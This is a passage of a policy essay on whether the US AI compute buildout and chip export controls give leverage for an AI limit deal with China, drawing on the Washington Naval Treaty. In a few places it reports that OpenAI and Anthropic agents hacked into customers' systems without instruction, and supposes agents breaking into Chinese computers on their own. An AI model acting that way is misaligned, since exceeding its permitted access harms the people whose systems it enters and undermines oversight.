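Some Chinese experts also distrust the Cold War precedents that Americans like to cite. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to work toward cooperation on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

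These statements are decent evidence that Beijing would refuse to slow down while Washington tightened its chip controls, but weak evidence about other terms. The commerce ministry was answering one executive's blog post, and none of the officials or scholars named a ratio that China would accept. Governments also have reasons to sound unyielding before talks. The Japanese navy said it "absolutely" required 70% a few months before Japan accepted 60%.

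A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is more revealing because he was not speaking for the government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that Liu described AI development as a cruel arms race he had no choice but to join, since other companies would carry on if he stopped. This suggests he might welcome a mutual slowdown. But he also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. A deal that kept American companies permanently ahead would not meet that objection.

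### Does a wide lead bring a rival to terms?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would decisively win the race to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He expected Chinese leaders to negotiate because they would know they could not win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, China would accept safety norms and rules against the spread of superintelligence. His model was nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the system with its military power.

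Aschenbrenner would finish the program and then negotiate. He considered an earlier treaty fanciful because a lead of a few months might be decisive, and a cheat could gain one through a secret crash program. In a footnote, he cited the Washington Naval Treaty as a case in which disarmament during rapid change had reduced stability. Hughes, by contrast, had offered to scrap ships before they were finished. Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has not held up so far. He expected electricity to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and thought China might well outbuild the United States.

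Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2026. It expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It cites a study estimating that the American advantage in compute will be about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its restrictions. Anthropic lists subjects on which Beijing might cooperate but does not say what Washington would give in return.

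Amodei sees the lead mainly as time that American companies can spend on safety. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He proposes talks with China, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that he calls the higher forms of global agreement "unlikely". In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said his worry about a race was that the two countries might be equally matched. A wide lead would ease that worry even without an agreement with Beijing.

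A wider lead improves the leader's terms, but it does not obviously make a deal more likely. In the worked example, racing gave the leader 70 of a prize worth 100 and the rival 30, before costs of 20 and 15. Both would therefore accept a deal that gave the rival between 15 and 50. Suppose the lead widens until racing gives the leader 90 and the rival 10. After the same costs, racing is worth 70 to the leader and −5 to the rival. The rival would accept any share, as Aschenbrenner expects, but the leader would concede at most 30. The range of shares acceptable to both moves from 15–50 to 0–30 and becomes slightly narrower.

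A winning country therefore needs some other reason to make concessions. Aschenbrenner's reason is that China might otherwise attack in desperation to sabotage the Western effort. Bauschard treats the same danger as an objection, writing that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act was ending. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became durable. If so, the danger would be greatest when American leverage was at its peak.

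Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would reverse the order. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. A pause would do more than any speech to make an American promise to stop believable. It would also give Beijing a concession before Beijing had agreed to anything, like the one Britain made when it stopped building warships in 1919.

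### Could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Parrack argues that it could, because its main advantage is in chips. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On these figures, research speed would rise roughly with the square root of compute, since researchers cannot split their work perfectly across more chips. The American lab would need only 29% of its compute to match the Chinese lab's speed, and could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

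Parrack applies the same reasoning to whole countries. If the United States had 9 units of compute to China's 1, and China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and have 17 times as much left for deployment as China. This assumes that the United States matches China's research compute only once. If four American labs each matched it separately, they would use 2 of the 9 units, and the ratio would fall to 14 to 1.

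He also thinks slower research might delay progress only a little, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could take much of the American lead in research overnight, whereas it cannot copy a stock of chips in the same way. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) similarly argues that people who expect pacing to let China win the race misread China's capabilities.

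Parrack considers three objections, and at least two seem serious given the numbers. The first is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If four Chinese labs of equal size merged their research, they would have more compute than the American lab (4 units to 3.5). The second is that export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly. If the national ratio fell to 3:1, the American advantage in deployment would fall from 17:1 to 5:1. The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The effect of that is harder to quantify because it depends on how quickly Washington noticed and sped up again.

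If Parrack is right, American leaders do not need a treaty to slow their own research, so they would lose less if negotiations failed. But Beijing might then expect the slowdown without conceding anything in return. By his numbers, the two countries could have equal compute for research while the US has 17 times as much for deployment. That will reassure Americans, but a Chinese official may see a treaty that keeps China in second place.

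### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling, meaning that it would hold back China's AI progress, to encourage a mutual deal. Under that deal, Washington would give up the throttling and both countries would pace.

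This is a compellent threat in Schelling's sense, and it includes a promise to relent if China complies, which the other arguments for a lead leave out. Anthropic and Amodei want to keep the lead whatever China does. If China objects to being in second place, Washington would have to offer a deal that lets it catch up, at least in frontier research, and keep a way to slow China down if it refused, most obviously chip controls.

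Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) helps estimate how much leverage the threat would provide. It projects the ratio of American compute to all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. It compares a looser policy, under which Chinese firms could rent American chips through the big American cloud companies, with strict enforcement against smuggling, foreign rental and licensed sales. The results for 2030 depend heavily on China's own chip factories.

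| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would reduce China's compute, relative to the United States, to less than a third of what it would be under the looser policy if Chinese production grows slowly, but only to about 60% if production grows quickly. Throttling is therefore a strong threat now but may be much weaker by 2030. Better Chinese factories would also weaken the threat to outbuild China.

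Rhodium Group projects that the ratio for 2027 will be 6 to 1 before strict enforcement and 12 to 1 after it. In three of the four outcomes in the table, China would do better by waiting than by accepting a freeze at 6 to 1. The freeze would be better for China only in the 17 to 1 outcome. To prefer the freeze, Beijing would have to believe both that Washington would enforce its controls and that Chinese factories would fall short of expectations. Rhodium Group thinks neither policy is likely in full and expects a muddled path between them.

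Some scholars doubt that China must be threatened into accepting limits. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If Chinese leaders agree and fear losing control of AI, Washington could get restraint with few concessions, and threats might just convince them that safety was a pretext. If they mainly fear American dominance, Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger.

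### How denying chips differs from outbuilding a rival

The United States could raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 9:1 to 18:1 either by adding nine units of chips or by depriving China of half a unit. Denial would take one-eighteenth as many chips and would lower the world's total compute, whereas building would add to the compute that a limit is supposed to restrain.

The US government has much firmer control over exports than over data centers. It can issue or refuse an export license without buying anyone's land, and companies have operated under chip controls since 2022. An American president's promise to relax those controls is therefore easier to believe than a promise to halt private construction. But the government cannot take chips back once they arrive in China, so if it sends them before China has kept its side of the deal, it has to trust China to do so. Sending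 the chips in instalments would reduce that risk.

Denying a rival chips gives more offense than building more data centers, because American companies build data centers for their own customers, while a chip ban has no purpose other than holding someone back. A ban also encourages the rival to find substitutes. Rhodium Group wrote in *Back to the Future* that the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Against this kind of argument, Anthropic says that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that there is little evidence its factories will challenge American leadership. Both could be right, since China may be trying harder without much success yet. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that scarce chips and uncertain access to American models may also have raised the value of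 open models that companies can run themselves.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed the biggest gap in the export controls. Rhodium Group reports that a new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centers, requires licenses for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and restricts Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. If the rule cut off everything that Chinese companies use abroad, China would lose more than a third of its compute by ChinaTalk's count, and Washington could offer to restore that access in a deal.

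### Chips for sale and rare earths

Washington has already experimented with selling access to AI chips, mostly in exchange for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, after Trump had first demanded 20%. The deal covered Nvidia's weakened H20. On 8 December, Trump announced that companies could sell stronger chips, including the H200, for a 25% share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

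Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". Brookings quotes him in a commentary that defends looser controls, on the grounds that badly designed controls have often backfired and that the country has other interests to protect, such as its share of the world market. Neither critics nor defenders could point to any limit on Chinese AI obtained in return for the sales.

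Beijing did not rush to accept Nvidia's chips. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* noted in autumn 2025 that China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy them. FDD reported that the authorities planned to restrict some of the newly approved chips and exclude them from subsidies. In mid-2026 a reader's comment on the Asia Society's website claimed that none of the ten approved Chinese firms had received an H200, because Beijing had told them to hold off. The comment is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the earlier instructions.

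The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) takes China's refusals at face value and concludes that China doesn't want the chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China was bluffing, probably to get Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest (2025). He puts China's capacity to make 7-nanometer chips, which are several generations behind the best, at between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth of America's. The regulator's repeated warnings against buying suggest that companies did want the chips, since the warnings would otherwise have been unnecessary. Beijing would apparently give up some independence for good enough chips, but chips that are a generation or two old may not be good enough.

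China has leverage of its own because it dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, motors and many weapons. *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) reports that when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, they suspended their dispute over tariffs and rare earths for a year but did not change the controls on AI chips. The United States did suspend a separate rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and China paused its new curbs on rare earths.

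That exchange shows that China can get Washington to trade away an export restriction without conceding anything on AI. According to The National Interest, fear of such disruption is already reshaping American strategy, and Rhodium Group lists fear of retaliation among the reasons strict enforcement may never come. Threatening to restrict China's chip supply therefore invites Beijing to threaten the supply of rare earths to American factories. Building data centers is less likely to provoke such a threat, because Beijing would struggle to justify a rare-earth embargo as a response to construction inside the United States.

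### Can a permanent control be a bargaining chip?

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims are compatible if China is frightened enough of AI to slow down for its own sake, but hard to combine if it would need concessions to agree. Controls that stay in place whether or not Beijing agrees are a threat without an assurance of relief, so easing them cannot be one of those concessions.

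If Washington offers to lift export controls, it weakens the case for having them. Anthropic defends the controls by arguing that an authoritarian government must not lead in AI, and a Chinese promise to pace research would not remove that concern. Over the past two years, the administration has also sold licenses for 15% and then 25% of revenue. This taught Beijing that the terms change, so it may wait for better ones. The November rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi, so Beijing could not easily tell whether the rule was meant to last or to give Trump something to trade.

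Washington could instead divide the controls, keeping the ban on the most advanced chipmaking machines permanently while treating some chip sales, or foreign rental, as negotiable. Selling one unit, only a ninth of the American stock, would double China's stock and bring the ratio to 4.5 to 1 if the American stock stayed at 9. American companies would be paid for the chips. Hughes had no such option, because he could not realistically have sold Japan battleships to improve its ratio.

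Renting chips to China would be safer for Washington than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks the agreement. Rhodium Group's looser policy would route Chinese access through American cloud companies. Beijing would probably value rented chips much less than chips it owned, because Washington could take back China's larger share overnight. Beijing might ask to own at least enough chips to continue its research if Washington cut off access.

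Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence has a similar weakness. Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's promise to share a finished missile defense, and Liu's blog post suggests that China would not believe an American promise to share AI either. China would have more reason to trust benefits it already held, such as a copy of a model it could run on its own chips. But if Beijing could run a copy without American permission, it could also adapt that copy for its military.

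## Has building brought an agreement nearer or pushed it away?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, while American companies were building data centers at a record pace. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to open a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No official on either side has publicly offered or requested a limit on compute, and Trump cited the American lead as his reason for refusing closer cooperation. So the buildout has not brought a limit visibly nearer. It could push one away if it provokes China to build more, gives more people a stake in continuing the buildout, produces a dangerous system before negotiations finish, or tempts China to sabotage American sites.

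### Three meetings

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the results as gains for American workers, farmers and industry. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic. But the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind.

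Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists one result on AI. The countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, ruled out going much further, writing that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance".

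Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the two leaders agreed to involve humans in military AI decisions. Bessent first said this covered any military decision that AI makes, then said it covered major operations. Either version goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement, so the evidence for it is mostly Bessent's word.

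| Meeting | What they agreed about AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No specific measure | Tariffs, export controls, Taiwan |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident, rare-earth supplies |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Chip controls, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods |

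### Did anyone ask for a limit?

Official statements from China and the United States suggest that an agreement is not close. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry answered that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese account of the meeting included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

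One remark by Trump could be a sign that Beijing asked for something in private. On 26 September, he told reporters that "they" wanted to "stop our progress" because the United States was far ahead of China. Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) places the remark right after he mentions his talk with Xi, so "they" seems to mean the Chinese. But *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, places it after a complaint about people who want to "put on brakes", who sound more like his American critics.

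In November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department unilaterally issued a rule on the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule sets a threshold of 12 million in total processing performance for certain kinds of access, equal to about 750 H100s, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule was issued.

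Governments can keep an offer secret. A week before Hughes's speech in 1921, the American plan to scrap fifteen unfinished ships was still secret. But by then Britain had already sought a naval agreement twice, and the US Senate had called for talks on the subject. Nothing comparable on compute has come from either government.

### Why they were talking

The US and Chinese presidents would probably have met even without any AI buildout, because trade explains their meetings better than data centers do. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Beijing used the May summit to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders extended the truce by two months at the September meeting, and that China agreed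 to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal.

The security incidents explain the incident channel well. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents hacked into customers' systems without being told to, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. However, AI was already a possible topic for the May summit, so the summer's incidents cannot have put AI on the agenda.

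Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. That may be bravado, but if the buildout had frightened Beijing into talking, one would expect Chinese commentators to sound worried about it. In CSIS's reading, Beijing's one fear about American power concerns export controls, which supports Goldstein and Salib's idea of trading away throttling more than the idea of outbuilding China.

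It is hard to see what the United States gained from its lead. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump got little from the three summits while Xi's position improved. The tariff cuts are still unfinished, and the two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Will China build more in response?

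Japan's navy had wanted an eight-eight fleet since 1907, but the government finished funding it only in 1920, partly in response to the American program of 1916. That program gave Hughes his leverage, but it also gave Japan a reason to fund the fleet he wanted it to give up. American data centers could have the same effect, since a Chinese leader who sees a widening gap may decide to spend more on closing it.

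The best reply to the objection that American building provokes China to build more is that China already builds about as fast as its supply of chips allows. Further provocation wouldn't enable its factories to make more high-bandwidth memory, and Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the present buildout began. American companies are also building for their customers, which gives less offense than a fleet aimed at Japan did.

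This reply holds for the next year or two. Over a longer period, alarm in Beijing could affect how much the state invests in chip factories, and by Rhodium Group's projections those factories could determine how much leverage the United States has left in 2030. Such investment wouldn't show up in satellite images of Chinese data centers today, but it could erase most of the American advantage by then.

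China can also respond by means other than data centers, much as the naval powers turned to cruisers after 1922. According to Li (2026), *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Beijing is weighing controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and chip designs. Li sees the AI dialogue itself as a sign that the two governments are now competing over the rules for AI as well as over the models.

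### Owners who want to continue

Hayes warned that a weapon kept as a bargaining chip acquires contractors and officials who depend on it. Data centers have even more dependents, because lenders, tenants and shareholders also rely on them. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known advocate of slowing down, is preparing to go public and seeks a $2 trillion valuation, according to KSL. Its prospectus repeats Amodei's warning that AI could endanger humanity. Investors who buy shares despite the warning will be paying for growth that a compute limit would reduce.

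These owners have good access to the government. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic were among those expected at Trump's White House meeting on 29 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson was also due to attend. The day before the meeting, he said the country did not need a moratorium and would lose the race to China if it regulated too heavily.

But building more data centers also leads more neighbors to object, as the November ballot measures showed. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by KSL, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Organized interests that want building to continue can also be overruled, as President Harding did in 1921 when the US Navy's General Board wanted the warships under construction finished.

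Local opponents of data centers may be weaker allies for a treaty than one would expect from their numbers. A town that objects to a data center is satisfied once the developer moves it to another county, but a national halt would hurt data center owners wherever their sites are. The owners' potential losses also grow every month, as companies lease data centers that haven't been built yet and sell bonds against them.

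### The dangerous system could come first

Hughes's leverage did not add to the danger while he negotiated, because unfinished battleships could not fight. But a data center starts work as soon as its first building opens. If a limit is meant to prevent a dangerous AI system, building data centers for leverage adds to the computing power that could produce one.

This would matter even if talks were short. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, it would be nine times as large after two years of talks. If the compute needed for a given ability also kept halving every eight months, developers would need only an eighth as much for the same ability. Together, these trends would give developers the equivalent of 72 times as much compute as when the talks began.

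A defender of the buildout can answer that computing capacity can grow without increasing the danger. By Parrack's estimates, American labs could slow their research to the Chinese pace and use the new data centers to serve customers. The government could then restrain research while letting construction continue as leverage. This would be the safest way to use the buildout to get an agreement, but it requires a limit on research that Washington can enforce on American labs, and so far the companies have signed only a voluntary accord.

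The administration instead argues that the American lead is itself protective. Trump said in September that winning the competition with China would help address AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Bessent called the lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer systems. A lead might well help against those models, but it would do less about the rogue agents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, because American companies had built them.

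An accident could also make a deal possible by frightening both governments. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers significant safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before major incidents. That may be a fair prediction, but relying on an accident would be reckless, since nobody can ensure that it would be bad enough to persuade people and no worse.

### A rival could attack the buildout

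In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country will try to stop a rival that is approaching superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In their account, the country that is behind fears that the leader might succeed and dominate everyone else, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Sabotage would address both fears. The country could start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and as a last resort bomb the data centers.

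"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is especially critical of proposals for a secretive government crash program to build superintelligence, because China would notice the huge site the program needed and might attack it.

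A compute buildout gives a government leverage only if its rival can see the buildout. But a government that threatens to complete its half-finished data centers unless it gets a deal also tells its rival what to attack and by when.

The threat of sabotage could nevertheless make a deal easier. In the first version of the worked example, both sides would accept a deal that gave the rival between 15 and 50. If each also expected to lose 10 to the other's sabotage, the range would widen to between 5 and 60. This works only until an attack happens, because an American president would then find it very hard to offer China anything.

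There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would go as Hendrycks and his coauthors expect. American compute is spread over many sites and several owners, and a spoiled training run might set a lab back only weeks. Bombing a site in Texas would risk war with a nuclear power. A rival would also have no obvious moment to strike during an ordinary commercial buildout, because the same data center can be used to serve customers or to train the next model. Cyberattacks are much more plausible than bombs, but they would only slow the leader down.

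That ambiguity also creates a risk that a frightened government might mistake ordinary construction for a bid for dominance, or an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers on their own initiative, the Chinese government would need to hear quickly that nobody had ordered it. The incident channel could help here, even though it sets no limits.

### Why the timing is worse than in 1921

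AI systems, unlike battleships, increasingly help to build their successors, so a small lead in AI could grow by itself. Suppose that American labs are three months ahead when their systems become able to speed up research tenfold. By the time Chinese labs reach the same point, the Americans will have done research that would previously have taken 30 months. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be far smaller, because experiments need chips and time and methods leak between labs.

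A leader that expects its advantage to grow like this has less reason to make a deal. As in the earlier example of a widening lead, it will concede less, even as its rival becomes willing to accept almost any terms.

The leader's promises also become harder for the rival to believe. Suppose the two sign a deal today that gives the rival 30 percent of the prize and the leader 70 percent, but a year later the leader could get 75 percent by breaking it. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to do something drastic, such as sabotage, while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and goodwill at the signing does not solve it.

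A limit could solve the problem if it stopped the lead from growing. A ceiling on AI research would do that, provided each side could verify that the other was complying. A construction halt would be easier to verify, but it would not be enough, because the leader could go on automating its research with the chips it already had.

Trump's comments in September fit this pattern. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than the Chinese. He was talking about ordinary commercial advantage, though. He has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a hoax, so his refusal does not depend on a theory about runaway research. A president who believed that theory might be even less willing to share the lead, or might be frightened enough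 to stop.

The United States was also ahead in 1921, with more warships under construction and more money than its rivals, and it still offered to limit its navy. But it expected the finished fleet to be a burden on taxpayers, and without bases in the western Pacific, even that fleet would have struggled to defeat Japan in Japanese waters. A decisive lead in AI would be worth much more to whoever held it than that fleet would have been to the United States.

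Neither government yet knows whether the American lead will become decisive, and that uncertainty is the best hope for those who want a limit. American officials have to allow for theft, better Chinese factories and an AI system they can't control. While those doubts last, a deal protects both sides against a bad outcome. This suggests negotiating early, before AI has taken over most of the research, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait until American victory was clear. However, most of the buildout's leverage comes from continuing to build.

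### The case against signing any limit

Just before the May summit, the R Street Institute advised the administration to talk to China about AI but not to sign anything. It fears that a productive dialogue can drift into binding limits, which then hold back whichever country honors them. It takes the naval treaty as a warning, because the other signatories had spent years designing their ships and planning their navies around its limits when Japan left and built freely.

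The institute also disliked Bessent's leading role, because it thinks finance officials should not set technical standards and might agree to measurable commitments just to have something to announce. It preferred voluntary norms, crisis channels modeled on the Cold War hotline, and a gradual consensus on military AI. The 2026 talks have since gone almost exactly as opponents of a treaty wanted, with the governments agreeing to an incident channel, a continuing dialogue and, by Bessent's account, a principle for military AI.

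Critics of Amodei's slowdown proposal add that the United States could lose the race outright. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models, free to download and modify, that everyone else builds on. He thinks the plan threatens both, since nobody can inspect or recall an open model after its release. China already leads in open models, and he cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese open model.

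Supporters of a compute treaty have a fairly good answer to the institute's historical examples. Japan gave the two years' notice that the naval treaty required, so its rivals had time to react. The treaty was also not the only limit on the American navy, because Congress did not authorize a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. The Biological Weapons Convention, the institute's example of secret cheating, had no inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips and inspecting data centers because they do not expect countries to comply on trust.

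A country with a large lead in chips would also be in little danger if the other side left the agreement. If a treaty froze the ratio at 9 to 1 and China then left and tripled its stock every year, China would need two years to reach the frozen American level. The United States would see much of the construction by satellite and could start building again itself. The institute's argument is stronger for a research ceiling, where a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed.

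The dispute over this history reflects a disagreement about what happens without a treaty. The R Street Institute and Leavy compare a limit with continued American leadership, so almost any limit looks like a sacrifice to them. Scher and colleagues compare it with a race that they expect to kill everyone, whichever country wins, so they would accept a good deal of risk from cheating. Leavy's complaint applies less to a treaty than to Amodei's plan, which would start with American companies, because a compute limit agreed with China would also bind Alibaba, the developer of Qwen.
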